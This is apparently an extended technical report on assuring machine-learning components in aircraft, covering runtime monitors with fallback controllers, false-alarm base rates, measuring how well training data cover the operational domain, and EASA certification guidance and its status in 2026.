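
Ward and colleagues trained controllers in one environment, then tested them there and in a second one. They used a pair of small artificial caves and a pair of large ones built from laser scans of real underground spaces. Each controller flew the same 100 pairs of start and goal points in each environment. The table gives the success rate and average time.

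| Environment | Learned | Safety | Switching | Plain sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block (small, training) | 100%, 36 s | 100%, 40 s | 99%, 39 s | 98%, 35 s |
| Pillars (small, new) | 71%, 28 s | 94%, 60 s | 92%, 51 s | 93%, 37 s |
| Tunnels (large, training) | 88%, 43 s | 93%, 145 s | 92%, 46 s | 90%, 46 s |
| Chamber (large, new) | 76%, 38 s | 86%, 133 s | 84%, 51 s | 78%, 41 s |

The case for monitoring looks strong in the chamber, where the switching controller succeeded almost as often as the safety controller and took less than half the time. Among the pillars, it succeeded in 21 more flights out of 100 than the learned controller alone, far more than chance would explain. In the chamber, it succeeded in 8 more, which could be chance given only 100 flights.

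Ward and colleagues say that the switching controller combines the speed of one controller with the safety of the other. The table supports a weaker claim, because the switching controller succeeded slightly less often than the safety controller in all four environments. Among the pillars, plain sampling was faster than the switching controller and about as successful, even though it used no learning or monitor.

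They suggest two reasons for the lost flights. The monitor may misjudge some surroundings, or the safety controller may fail more often when it takes over partway, because the switch tends to happen close to obstacles or in difficult states of motion. The second reason would matter for any design with a fallback, since tests that start the fallback from rest don't measure how well it works after the model has already made the situation difficult.

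### How many alarms are real

A monitor that catches 99 per cent of inputs from outside the domain, with false alarms on only 1 per cent of the others, seems very good. Suppose that 1 input in 10,000 is from outside. Out of a million inputs:

| | Inputs | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the domain | 100 | 99 |
| Inside the domain | 999,900 | 9,999 |

Only 99 of the 10,098 alarms are real, or about 1 per cent. With π as the share of inputs from outside, d as the detection rate and f as the false-alarm rate, the general formula is

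share of alarms that are real = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate f would have to fall to about 1 in 10,000, which is also the share of inputs from outside the training conditions. Detecting more of those inputs would hardly help, since catching all 100 instead of 99 would add only one real alarm.

Erbacher (2022) recalls in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* that Stefan Axelsson described the same problem for computer intrusion detection in 2000. Erbacher reports that most machine-learning detectors still raise false alarms on about one input in 100, and only a few reach one in 1,000. At one in 1,000, 9 per cent of the alarms in the example would be real.

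For learned controllers, even a 1 per cent false-alarm rate may be optimistic. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) tested detectors on nine kinds of anomaly, with thresholds set to catch 95 per cent of them. One detector's false-alarm rate averaged 38 per cent and ranged from under 1 per cent to 88 per cent, depending on the anomaly. A developer who tested it on only one or two kinds could easily misjudge how often it raises false alarms.

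The number of false alarms also depends on how often the monitor checks. *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (2026) calculates that, in an industrial plant with one decision every 30 seconds, a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent means about 29 false alarms a day. At the DLR detector's 15 images a second, the same rate would mean one about every 7 seconds.

Designers can require several alarms in a row before the system responds. If false alarms were independent, the probability of three in a row would be one in a million, and at 15 images a second the wait would be only 0.2 seconds. But successive images show nearly the same scene, so an unusual but harmless runway may cause a false alarm on all of them.

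A stricter threshold also reduces false alarms but increases misses, as *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) found when it corrected the thresholds of several detectors for repeated checking. Conversely, one setting in *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts* guaranteed at most 10 per cent misses but allowed up to 90 per cent false alarms.

A developer can calibrate the monitor's threshold to bound missed detections, as in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023). But the bound weakens as conditions in service depart from those in the calibration data, so it is least reliable in the unfamiliar conditions the monitor is needed for.

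This arithmetic is a much weaker objection to a monitor that checks altitude or runway elevation. An aircraft parked at Bar Yehuda is certainly below sea level, and a false alarm there would require a very large measurement error. Such a monitor may still reject take-offs that the model would have handled well, but it doesn't give the crew large numbers of random alarms.

### Handing over close to the ground

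An aircraft 200 feet above the runway and descending at 700 feet per minute will touch down in about 17 seconds. If an alarm comes at that height, and the monitor takes 0.2 seconds to confirm it and the pilot another 5 to understand it and take control, the aircraft will be at about 140 feet with 12 seconds left. If the alarm comes at 50 feet, the aircraft will touch down in about 4 seconds, before the pilot has taken over. Levelling off before touchdown adds a little time, but it is also a bad time for the pilot to take control.

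An automatic fallback can take over in a fraction of a second, but its first command may differ from the model's last one. If the model was holding 3 degrees of elevator and the conventional controller computes 6, the aircraft pitches abruptly. Blending the commands over a second or two avoids the jump, but the model keeps partial control for that long after the alarm.

The monitor may also switch back and forth between the two functions, which Torens and colleagues call chattering. Designers can prevent this by setting different limits for stopping the model and letting it resume. For example, the model might stop at a lower limit of 20 metres and resume only above 22 metres. They also ask whether a model should be allowed to resume after leaving its domain. If it may not, even a brief excursion disables it for the rest of the flight.

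An earlier warning gives the fallback more time but shrinks the usable domain. If a drone descends at 2 metres per second and its operator needs 5 seconds to respond, the warning for a minimum altitude of 20 metres has to come at 30 metres. For the DLR detector, that would take up a third of the permitted band from 20 to 50 metres.

The drone also has to leave that band to land, because the last 20 metres of the descent are outside it. The decision to land must therefore come before the detector reaches its limit, and something else has to watch for anyone who walks onto the pad afterwards.

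According to Torens and colleagues, ASTM F3269-21, the industry standard for runtime assurance on aircraft, contains general guidance on thresholds but no requirements on when or how to switch.

### A conventional controller, a pilot or an aborted manoeuvre

A conventional controller reacts fastest, and engineers can test it in advance from the states where it might have to take over. *Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning* (2020) notes that a recovery controller is generally easier to design than the main one, because it only has to keep the aircraft safe. The paper assumes that a safe one exists and studies when to switch to it. But in the simulated chamber, the safety controller failed in 14 of 100 flights, so a developer can't assume that the fallback will work.

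Torens and colleagues chose a pilot as the fallback for their detector. A pilot can handle situations that nobody programmed, and the choice suits this task because the pilot sees the camera image and can look for people in it. A warning light and a count of images rejected over the last 30 seconds would help the pilot decide whether to continue, but frequent false alarms would lead the pilot to ignore the light. A pilot would be a poor fallback for a controller that stabilises the aircraft many times a second.

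To abort an approach, the crew makes a go-around, stopping the descent and climbing away from the ground to gain time before trying again. They can abort a take-off only while the aircraft can still stop on the remaining runway, and after that they have to fly.

Go-arounds carry their own risks. Aviation news outlet FlightGlobal reports that they occur on one to three flights in every 1,000, and that one in ten go-around reports records a potentially hazardous outcome, such as exceeding the aircraft's performance limits. The Flight Safety Foundation gives a similar figure, but it seems to come from the same 2013 conference in Europe, so it isn't independent confirmation. Crews may also be more likely to report go-arounds that went badly, so the true share may be lower.

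The Flight Safety Foundation's *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project* presents the other side. Failure to go around is the leading risk factor in approach and landing accidents, and crews follow go-around policy in only about 3 per cent of unstable approaches. A monitor that prompted them early could therefore help a great deal, especially since crews perform a go-around worse when they decide on it at the last second.

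Suppose that a monitor orders a go-around at every alarm, that 1 approach in 10,000 is outside the domain, and that the false-alarm rate is 1 per cent per approach, which is much better than 1 per cent per image. In 100,000 approaches, the monitor would catch about ten that were outside the domain and order about 1,000 unnecessary go-arounds, on top of the 100 to 300 go-arounds that happen anyway. If one in ten go-arounds had a potentially hazardous outcome, the unnecessary ones would produce about 100 such outcomes in order to avoid ten landings outside the domain, some of which the model would have flown well.

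### When the fallback is less safe than the model

Let q be the share of alarms that are real. Let R be the model's risk of failure outside its data, r its risk inside, and S the risk of the fallback including the handover. If S is about the same in both cases, switching at every alarm reduces the risk only when

S < qR + (1 − q)r

If q is 1 per cent and r is close to zero, the fallback has to be about a hundred times safer than the model is outside its training data. If the model would fail on one in ten landings outside that data, S must be below one in 1,000. If all the alarms are real, which is nearly true for a check of runway elevation, S only has to be smaller than R.

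Experiments with simulated robot arms suggest that this condition is hard to meet. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) saved the robot's state at many moments during a task, then restored each state and tried different responses. Even with an ideal detector that recognised every failure at once, stopping and starting again was better than never intervening only if false alarms occurred on no more than 2.0 to 3.3 per cent of successful attempts. A real monitor tuned to a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent did worse than never intervening.

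That comparison is about lost time, but a missed failure that caused a crash would be far worse than a wasted restart. Another result applies more directly to aircraft because it concerns whether intervention works at all. In one set of 66 failures, 14 included a moment from which continuing gave the robot a reasonable chance of success. Allowing a scripted recovery as well raised this to 34. Almost half had no moment from which either response was likely to work, so even a perfectly timed alarm wouldn't have saved those attempts. In other conditions, the same recovery made success less likely.

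In Fabisch and colleagues' spacecraft results, too, switching to the conventional controller would have helped after a change in the starting attitude but made matters worse if the monitor had switched on detecting slow flaps. Distance from the training data can't distinguish these cases, because it contains no information about the conventional controller.

The answer can also change during a single approach. At 2,000 feet a go-around is usually easy, and responding to a doubtful alarm uses little more than fuel and time. At 50 feet handing over control may be more dangerous than letting the model continue, so a designer might reasonably let it complete the landing. Automatic landing systems for very low visibility already use a similar rule. If one of the redundant parts fails above a set alert height, often 100 or 200 feet, the crew goes around, but below that height the landing continues.

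The continued landing is acceptable there because the remaining parts have been shown to work in those conditions. A learned model has no such evidence outside its training data. To justify continuing, its developer would need to test the model just beyond its limits and the fallback from the same heights and speeds. Without those tests, the monitor must finish its check while a go-around is still easy, so it cannot be relied on for conditions that first appear in the last few seconds, such as wind shear just above the runway.

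## Whether the limits of the data can be found

A developer must locate a gap in the data to restrict the model, to choose flights that would fill the gap, or to decide which conditions should trigger a monitor. A developer who has listed every parameter that matters can find gaps mostly by counting, although the result depends on how they count. Counting doesn't reveal a gap that involves a parameter missing from the list.

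### Counting the data in each cell

To measure coverage, the developer divides the range of each parameter into intervals. A cell combines one interval from each parameter, for example Mach 0.1 to 0.2, 0 to 3,000 ft, a light crosswind and a wet runway. The developer removes cells that cannot occur, such as those in which an aircraft stands still at 15,000 ft, and counts the recordings in each remaining cell.

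With k intervals for each of n parameters, there are kⁿ cells before any removals:

| Parameters | Cells, 5 intervals each | Cells, 10 intervals each | Pairs of intervals, 5 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 100 | 25 |
| 6 | 15,625 | 1,000,000 | 375 |
| 10 | 9,765,625 | 10,000,000,000 | 1,125 |

Even if each of 100,000 take-offs fell into a different cell, they would reach only about 1 per cent of the 9,765,625 cells. One recording in a cell is also weak evidence. A 1 per cent bound requires 299 failure-free take-offs, so establishing that bound separately for every cell would require about 2.9 billion.

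The last column of the table is for a less demanding check, which tests only whether each interval of one parameter occurs together with each interval of every other parameter. With ten parameters, a single recording covers 45 of the 1,125 pairs of intervals. But the data could include every pair of conditions among a wet runway, a strong crosswind, darkness and a heavy load, and still include no take-off with all four.

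Wide intervals can hide a gap. The take-off constituent's altitude range is −1,300 to 15,000 ft, and if it were divided into five equal intervals, the lowest would be −1,300 to 1,960 ft. That interval includes every coastal airport, so it would contain plenty of data and the gap below sea level would not show. Intervals of 100 ft would reveal the gap, because 13 of them lie below sea level and ten take-offs can't occupy them all, but they would also multiply the number of cells by more than 30.

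Errors in the data can also hide a gap. Kaakai and colleagues give the example of a scaling mistake that changes the altitude of a recording at Mach 0.35 from 20,000 ft to 2,000 ft. The false point lies inside the take-off domain, so its cell counts as covered even though no aircraft flew there.

The Good–Turing estimate gives a rough idea of how often an aircraft will enter an empty cell, one with no recordings. It divides the number of cells with exactly one recording by the total number of recordings. If 100,000 take-offs have been recorded and 2,000 cells hold exactly one each, about 2 per cent of future take-offs will fall into cells that are now empty. The estimate assumes that the operator keeps flying the same mix of routes.

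### Reducing the number of cells

Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, propose five steps for making the count manageable:

1. Group related parameters. The type and intensity of precipitation can become one parameter, if the developer checks that merging them hides no difference that matters for safety.
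2. Work out how the remaining parameters depend on one another. Some dependencies follow from physics, and the developer has to estimate others from data.
3. Remove cells. Physics can prove that a combination is impossible or harmless. Statistics can only show that it is unlikely, so removing a cell for that reason needs the certification authority's agreement.
4. Choose the intervals, making them narrower where a small change matters more for safety.
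5. Count the cells that contain at least one data point. Coverage is sufficient only when no required cell is empty. Until then, the developer turns the empty cells into new test scenarios, runs them and counts again.

The method was tried on VCAS, a simplified vertical collision avoidance system. This test involved too few parameters to need the first step, and each parameter was divided into intervals of equal width.

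| Parameter | Range | Intervals at first | Intervals kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Height of the other aircraft relative to one's own | −1,500 to 1,500 ft | 100 | 100 |
| Own vertical speed | −3,200 to 3,200 ft/min | 32 | 32 |
| Other aircraft's vertical speed | −3,200 to 3,200 ft/min | 32 | 1 |
| Time to closest approach | 0 to 60 s | 60 | 60 |
| Previous instruction | 9 possibilities | 9 | 1 |

The first set of intervals makes 55,296,000 cells. Stefani and colleagues ignored the previous instruction and assumed that the other aircraft flies level, which left 192,000. They then used physics to remove encounters that can't end in a near collision, which they define as less than 100 ft of vertical separation. With t minutes left, the largest height difference that still matters is

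min(1,500 ft, 100 ft + 3,200 ft/min × t)

With 10 seconds left, this is 633 ft. They also removed every encounter in which the aircraft are moving apart vertically, which left 76,416 cells.

Stefani and colleagues' existing simulations had produced 1.97 million data points, but these occupied only 6,455 of the 192,000 cells, or 3.36 per cent. The team had removed more than two-thirds of those occupied cells as irrelevant, which left data in 2,001 of the remaining 76,416 cells, or 2.62 per cent. They had expected low coverage, because nobody had designed the simulations to cover the domain. The list of the 74,415 empty cells is useful because a team with a simulator can fill them.

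The paper describes the removals as conservative, but one of them is not. Suppose an aircraft is 50 ft below another and descending at 300 ft per minute, with 6 seconds to closest approach. The two are moving apart vertically, so the method removes the cell, yet they will pass with only 80 ft between them. The assumption that the intruder flies level matters even more, since a descending intruder can catch up with an aircraft below it. Most of the reduction came from fixing two parameters, which cut the count by a factor of 288, while removing cells on physical grounds cut it by a factor of only 2.5. The count therefore supports a claim about level intruders, not about the whole domain.

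Stefani and colleagues also point out that a data point in a cell shows only that someone tested the system there, not that the system behaved correctly.

### Why the proportions can look right

A second paper by Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, recommends checking representativeness before completeness, because correcting the proportions means adding data, which changes the combinations covered.

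They take one parameter at a time and compare the share of data that the developer expects in each interval, P, with the share actually there, Q:

D = Σ P · ln(P / Q)

This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the shares agree. They propose calling a value below 0.05 excellent and one of 0.5 or more a failure, but stress that these are not regulatory limits. They rejected the more familiar chi-squared test as unsuitable for large data sets, because its statistic grows with the number of data points even when the shares stay the same. If two intervals should be equally common, a split of 50.5 to 49.5 per cent passes at the usual 5 per cent significance level with 1,000 data points but fails with 100,000.

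The divergence has the opposite weakness. An empty interval would make it infinite, so Stefani and colleagues substitute a share of one in a million. Suppose one take-off in 10,000 should come from below sea level, but the data contain none and match in every other respect. D is then about 0.0004, which counts as excellent. The data set would lose the top grade only if the missing interval should account for roughly one take-off in 150 or more. A developer can't use this score to find gaps in rare conditions, so the separate count of cells is necessary.

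The recommended first source for the expected shares is real-world data. If those data come from the same airports as the training data, the two datasets will agree even where both are incomplete.

### Starting from the domain or from the data

The methods so far compare an existing domain with an existing data set. Cappi, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?*, start from the domain and build the data set to match it. Their example is a model that finds the runway in a camera image. They described the landing approach with six ranges, including a distance of 0.08 to 3 nautical miles from the aiming point and a roll of up to 10 degrees either way. They then worked out how these ranges affect the runway's position and shape in the image, and generated images from positions across the whole approach.

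In practice, the data also changed the domain. Cappi and colleagues limited it to runways with the standard threshold stripes, and to images that show the entire runway and no other runway the aircraft could be approaching. They generated the images with Google Earth Studio, which could not produce bad weather or realistic night scenes, so they restricted the whole system to clear daylight. They later added a second simulator that could produce other weather and lighting, which made that restriction unnecessary.

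They found that the data set had few images in which the runway looks large, as it does just before landing. They could find this gap because they had decided in advance what the images should include. Their other evidence of coverage is mostly visual, from plots of aircraft positions and airports. To check whether the training set was representative, they compared it with the test set, which they assumed represented the domain faithfully. The same tool generated most of both sets, so the agreement between them is weak evidence that the training set represents real approaches.

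Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, work in the other direction. They give each recorded state a score that is 1 at that state and falls towards 0 with distance. A new point's membership combines its scores a₁ … a_N from all the recorded states:

membership = 1 − (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) … (1 − a_N)

Two recorded states that each contribute 0.5 give a membership of 0.75. The spacing of the data determines how quickly the scores fall. The developer uses held-out recordings to set the membership threshold so that the domain wrongly excludes no more than, say, 10 per cent of future states from the same distribution.

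They tested this on the vertical and horizontal collision avoidance systems, using 622,110 and 385,925 recorded states respectively. The intended domains were known, so they could check the result. Over 99 per cent of the test points that the method accepted were in the intended domain. But it accepted only 59 per cent of the test points in the vertical system's domain and 46 per cent of those in the horizontal system's, because the recorded states did not cover large parts of either domain. The team had placed half of the test points close to recorded states, so the method probably accepts a smaller share of each domain as a whole.

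A domain derived from data in this way cannot by itself reveal a gap, because it leaves out any region without data. For the take-off model, the domain would end at sea level, and nothing in it would show that aircraft also take off below sea level. Using the data is therefore a reasonable way to find the model domain, but the constituent domain still has to come from the requirements.

### Empty regions inside a box

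The easiest way to derive a domain from data is to take the lowest and highest recorded values of each parameter. This draws a box around the data, and when parameters are correlated, much of the box contains no data.

Suppose an operator's recordings come from runways at every height from sea level to 14,000 ft, always in air within 20 °C of the standard temperature. The standard temperature falls by about 2 °C per 1,000 ft, so the recordings range from −5 to 35 °C at sea level and from −33 to 7 °C at 14,000 ft. A box bounded by the lowest and highest recorded heights and temperatures covers −33 to 35 °C at every height, and 41 per cent of it contains no data.

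The data leave two corners of the altitude and temperature range empty. One is hot air at 14,000 ft, which can be ignored because no runway that high reaches 35 °C. The other is very cold air at sea level, which is a real gap because it occurs in winter at Arctic airports. A count of cells shows that both corners are empty, but the developer needs knowledge from outside the data to tell which one matters.

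The stronger the correlation, the emptier the box. If the data for two parameters form an ellipse, the ellipse fills this share of the smallest box around it, where ρ is the correlation:

share filled = (π / 4) · √(1 − ρ²)

If the data on two parameters form an ellipse, they fill only part of the box defined by each parameter's minimum and maximum. They fill 79 per cent of the box when the correlation ρ is 0, 34 per cent when it is 0.9 and 11 per cent when it is 0.99. The share also falls as parameters are added, even if they are uncorrelated. A round cloud of data in ten dimensions fills only about 0.25 per cent of its box.

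A tighter alternative is the convex hull, the shape a rubber band would take if stretched around the points. Its edges can slope, so it fits the data closely when parameters are correlated, but it still includes any holes or indentations. In tests by Christensen and colleagues on artificial domains, the hull fit a ring about as well as their own method, because the hole was small. It did much worse on a domain of two separate discs, because it also covered the space between them.

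They then removed the most urgent encounters from the vertical collision avoidance data. These were all the states within 300 ft of the other aircraft's height and 8 seconds of closest approach. The hull accepted 55 per cent of test points from the removed region, and their method accepted 4.2 per cent. That fell to 0.55 per cent when they also gave their method the removed points as examples of what to exclude. Developers with a real gap in their data usually have no such examples, so 4.2 per cent is the fairer figure.

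Their method also has trouble with more parameters. In a test with five, a fixed threshold of 0.5 accepted 86 per cent of the points outside the domain, while thresholds calibrated on held-back recordings excluded more than 93 per cent of them. Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that the method finds where data are dense, which is not necessarily where operation is safe.

### A parameter that nobody listed

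These methods all work with the parameters on the developer's list. Kaakai and colleagues call a data point a novelty if it looks valid only because the list omits something relevant. The list for their take-off model includes Mach number and altitude. An input of Mach 0.3 at 14,000 ft is within both ranges, but air temperature isn't on the list, and the recordings may all come from cooler air. In their example, the model then gives a response that would be right for Mach 0.225.

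A drop from Mach 0.3 to 0.225 exaggerates the effect of warmer air. Warmer air lowers the Mach number at a given airspeed because the speed of sound rises with the square root of absolute temperature, but the air at 14,000 ft would have to be at about 190 °C to lower it that much. On a day 30 °C warmer than standard, Mach 0.3 would become about 0.284.

An aircraft at Mach 0.3 and 14,000 ft has a true airspeed of about 189 knots in standard air and 199 knots in air 30 °C warmer. In the warmer air it needs about 11.5 per cent more kinetic energy and its engines tend to produce less thrust, so it uses more runway to reach the same Mach number. If the right command depends on this difference, the model can't give the right command in both cases, because they produce identical inputs and therefore the same output.

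A monitor that checks the listed parameters receives the same two numbers, 0.3 and 14,000 ft. Both are below their limits of 0.4 and 15,000 ft, so it raises no alarm. If the aircraft had a temperature check, someone would already have recognised that temperature matters, and the point would no longer be a novelty. Kaakai and colleagues suggest that checks on the model's output may still help when the response leaves its permitted range. But a response suited to Mach 0.225 is an ordinary take-off command, so such a check would probably pass it.

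A monitor is more likely to detect a condition missing from the training data if it measures something extra, as with the edge measure that revealed the tape on the DLR drone's lens. This works only if the condition changes something the aircraft measures.

Counting cells, like checking the listed ranges, misses any parameter that the developer did not list. If temperature is not listed, a recording made at Mach 0.3 and 14,000 ft on a cold day also counts as covering that cell for hot days. Suppose a developer has covered every cell for ten parameters, but all the recordings come from one temperature interval. Adding temperature as an eleventh parameter with five intervals reduces coverage from 100 to 20 per cent, although the data and the model are unchanged. The earlier figure overstated how much of the real conditions they covered.

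### Different lists for the same task

When several people describe the same domain, it becomes clear how much the description depends on its author. In *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, Werner and colleagues wrote domains for PYCASX, a collision avoidance program that combines a vertical and a horizontal system. They began with a description of how pilots would use it and listed conditions layer by layer. They decided which of these affect each learned component, then looked for more conditions in sensor properties, industry standards, existing data and a diagram of everything involved in an encounter.

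Werner and colleagues report 16 attributes for the horizontal system, although their table has 18 rows. The MLEAP consortium had used only six for ACAS Xu, which Werner and colleagues treat as equivalent to the horizontal system: the time left, the distance, two angles and the two speeds. The longer list includes all six and adds, among others, the type of aircraft, how fast the aircraft must be able to turn, and how long the pilot takes to react. Without the aircraft type, a developer could fill the data set with helicopters, and a monitor would not flag one in service. Turning ability matters because it affects which instruction is best.

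The comparison shows that a list of the model's inputs can leave out conditions on which the right output depends. The longer list may still be incomplete, since Werner and colleagues had no independent list to check it against. They say that part of the classification rests on the developers' judgement. The existing data set for the vertical system produced no new attributes, but it used only four attributes to describe encounters, so it was unlikely to produce any.

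A longer list of attributes also makes assumptions easier to challenge. Werner and colleagues, following earlier research, set the pilot's reaction time to 0 seconds. Taken literally, this puts every aircraft with a human pilot outside the domain. The six-attribute list doesn't mention reaction time, so a reader might not notice the assumption.

Authors who agree on a parameter may still choose different ranges for it. Werner's five co-authors also wrote Stefani's coverage study, published the same year. For the vertical system, Werner's paper lets the height difference reach 10,000 ft and the vertical speed 5,000 ft per minute, while Stefani's stops at 1,500 ft and 3,200 ft per minute. Stefani and colleagues say that their ranges served only to demonstrate the method. With Werner's ranges and the same interval width, their 192,000 cells would become about 2 million, and the 6,455 occupied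 cells would make up 0.3 per cent of the total instead of 3.36 per cent. A coverage figure therefore means little unless its authors also justify the ranges.

Another limitation is that Werner and colleagues use a table with one range per attribute, which can't show that the range for one attribute depends on the value of another. If aircraft under different flight rules have different speed limits, the table has to give one speed range that covers them all. The table therefore also includes any combinations of values within its ranges that the data don't cover.

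### What evidence would settle whether a domain is complete

Counting the recordings in each cell can establish the limits of the data for the listed parameters, once the developer and the authority have agreed on the ranges, the intervals, the cells to remove and the number of recordings each cell needs. No such procedure can establish that the list itself is complete. Werner and colleagues recommend expert review, standards and additional data sets, which can reveal missing parameters but can't prove that none remain.

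Having two teams write the list separately would be more informative than having one team review its own. If one team lists 16 parameters, the other lists 12, and 8 appear on both lists, a calculation that ecologists use to estimate animal populations suggests a total of

16 × 12 / 8 = 24

The two lists contain 20 different parameters between them, so about four would still be missing. The calculation assumes that the teams work independently, but teams with similar training will overlook similar things, so the true number is likely to be higher than the estimate. For the lists of 16 and 6 attributes, the calculation gives 16 × 6 / 6 = 16, which would mean that nothing is missing. That isn't credible, because both lists start from the inputs of much the same collision avoidance systems.

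The recordings can also show that a list of scenario types is too short, because some recordings may fit none of the types listed. *What Did I Learn?* (2025) describes two measures that De Gelder and colleagues introduced for automated cars. One is the share of the domain that the recorded scenarios cover, and the other is the share of the recorded driving that the listed types account for.

Another test compares the model's errors on take-offs that match in every listed parameter but come from different airports, seasons or aircraft. If the list is complete, knowing the season should not help to predict the error. If the model does worse in July than in January at the same Mach number and altitude, the list is missing something that changes with the season, such as temperature, though the test does not identify it. For image-based models, Cappi and colleagues suggest using explanation methods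 to find which features led to a detection. A runway detector might depend on tyre marks, for example, which some runways lack.

Neither test can reveal a condition that stayed the same throughout the recordings. If every recorded take-off was in cool air, the errors cannot show the effect of warm air. The strongest evidence would come from flights at new places and in new seasons, with the model computing commands while a conventional function controls the aircraft. If 3,000 independent flights of this kind produced no unexplained error, the developer could say with 95 per cent confidence that such errors occur on at most 0.1 per cent of flights from the same mix of places. A rarer effect, or one that appears only when the model's commands steer the aircraft, could still go unnoticed.

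Until those flights take place, a developer can restrict the model by where its data came from as well as by measured values. If the model may act only at the recorded airports, in the recorded months and on the same type of aircraft, many unlisted conditions will stay close to what they were in the recordings. This would rule out a hot July take-off from a high airport even if nobody had thought of temperature, whereas a monitor of Mach number and altitude would not detect the heat. The restriction makes the domain much smaller, however, and an unusually warm January could still bring conditions that the data lack.

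## How a restriction is documented and justified to a certification authority

A company seeking approval for a learned component (the applicant) has to tell the authority under what conditions the component may act and why the data support that. If the applicant has restricted the model, it must also explain what happens outside those conditions. For Europe, the fullest list of what to show is in Issue 02 of EASA's concept paper, published in March 2024.

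### What EASA asks an applicant to show

EASA gives each objective a code and suggests ways of meeting many of them. These are the ones that matter most for a restricted domain:

| Objective | What the applicant has to do | Application to the take-off function |
|---|---|---|
| CO-04 | Describe how people will use the system, its operational domain and its limitations | State that aircraft take off from runways as low as Bar Yehuda |
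| DA-02 | Write the constituent's requirements, including domain monitoring, detection of unusual inputs and data recording | Require a check of runway elevation before take-off |
| DA-03 | List the parameters of the constituent domain and trace them to the operational domain | Link the sea-level limit to the aircraft's own altitude range |
| DA-04 | Set requirements for the data, including completeness and representativeness | Decide how many take-offs each band of elevation needs |
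| DA-07 | Validate the requirements, including the domain | Ask experts to review the limit |
| DA-08, DA-09 | Pass on and validate requirements that arise during the learning work | Tell the safety engineers about the limit |
| DM-01, DM-07 | Collect data that match the domain, then verify them | Count the take-offs in each band |

The sea-level limit is a derived requirement, meaning that it doesn't come from any higher-level requirement. The developer added it only because there weren't enough recordings, so the engineers who assessed the aircraft's safety may have assumed that the learned function works at every runway. Objectives DA-08 and DA-09 require written evidence that those engineers received the new limit and considered its effects.

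EASA wants the review under DA-07 to include experts in the development of the constituent and experts in the system around it. The developers, who know which airports the recordings came from, may not know that an operator plans to fly to the Dead Sea.

EASA wants the training, validation and test sets each to be complete and representative. Dividing ten take-offs from below sea level among three sets leaves three or four in each. For less critical components, EASA may let some data appear in both the training and the test set. That would be a poor way to make up for having only ten take-offs, because the model would be tested partly on examples it was trained on.

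EASA expects experts to judge completeness case by case, using several methods, including the cell counts already described. It also suggests projecting the data onto a two- or three-dimensional plot and looking for empty spaces. This could miss the gap below sea level, which lies at the edge of the data and so would not appear as a hole.

The applicant uses the test set twice, first on the trained model and then on the version that runs on the aircraft's computer, which may use less precise numbers. Once in service, the aircraft has to record data to check that the system remains safe, track its performance and investigate accidents.

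### Where to write the limit down

An applicant can't simply copy Kaakai and colleagues' take-off example, because EASA's guidance has no separate model domain. EASA asks the applicant to judge completeness against the constituent's requirements and domain. In the example, that domain extends down to −1,300 ft, so the data are incomplete by that standard.

The applicant could argue that the requirements keep the model from acting below sea level, so the missing data don't matter. That argument is reasonable, but it works only if the authority accepts it. A simpler solution, which EASA's guidance allows, is to start the constituent's own domain at sea level and put the conventional function outside the constituent. The data are then complete for that domain, and the surrounding subsystem is responsible for lower runways.

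The choice may become easier once the joint industry standard is published. EUROCAE's *WG-114* lists Kaakai as a co-chair of the European half of the committee, so his separate model domain has a good chance of appearing in the standard.

### Binding rules, guidance and proposals

Existing airworthiness rules apply to an aircraft whether or not it contains a learned component. When those rules don't cover a novel feature, the authority can add a special condition that the applicant must meet. EASA reports that it already applies its concept papers to certification projects through special conditions. Guidance that is optional in general can therefore become compulsory for a particular project.

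EASA's *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* is a final special condition dated 19 April 2022. It prescribes the first concept paper, from December 2021, which covers only systems that assist people. An applicant therefore has to ask EASA which issue of the paper applies to its project.

EASA has also begun turning the guidance into general rules, and published the first proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. According to EASA's terms of reference, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the rulemaking builds on Issue 02. The proposal keeps the earlier emphasis on assurance, human factors and ethics, and covers systems that assist people or work with them. The main change is legal, in that EASA presents the proposal as detailed specifications that respond to the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act.

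The public comment period closed in March 2026, and AVweb reported in September that EASA had not yet published its responses. A second proposal will adapt the general framework to individual areas of aviation. The proposal's text is not binding until EASA completes this process.

EASA released proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper on 3 June 2026, with comments due by 12 August. It added reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (which works with explicit rules and logic) and advanced automation, in which a person may supervise remotely or not at all. In a paper for a September conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) still called Issue 03 "proposed". A team that trains a controller by reinforcement learning therefore has only draft guidance to work from.

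The joint standard, ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, is also late. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft until mid-September 2025. At that time, SAE International and EUROCAE aimed to publish the standard in June 2026. EUROCAE's target is now 31 December 2026 for the standard and June 2027 for a companion report on what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning.

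| Document | Status in early October 2026 | Effect on an applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Existing airworthiness rules | In force | Binding |
| EASA special condition on machine learning | Final since April 2022 | Binding on projects to which EASA applies it |
| Concept Paper Issue 02 | Final since March 2024 | Guidance |
| NPA 2025-07 | Comments closed, responses awaited | Proposal |
| Concept Paper Proposed Issue 03 | Comments closed | Draft guidance |
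| ED-324 / ARP6983 | Draft | None yet |
| FAA roadmap | Published in 2024 | Statement of plans |

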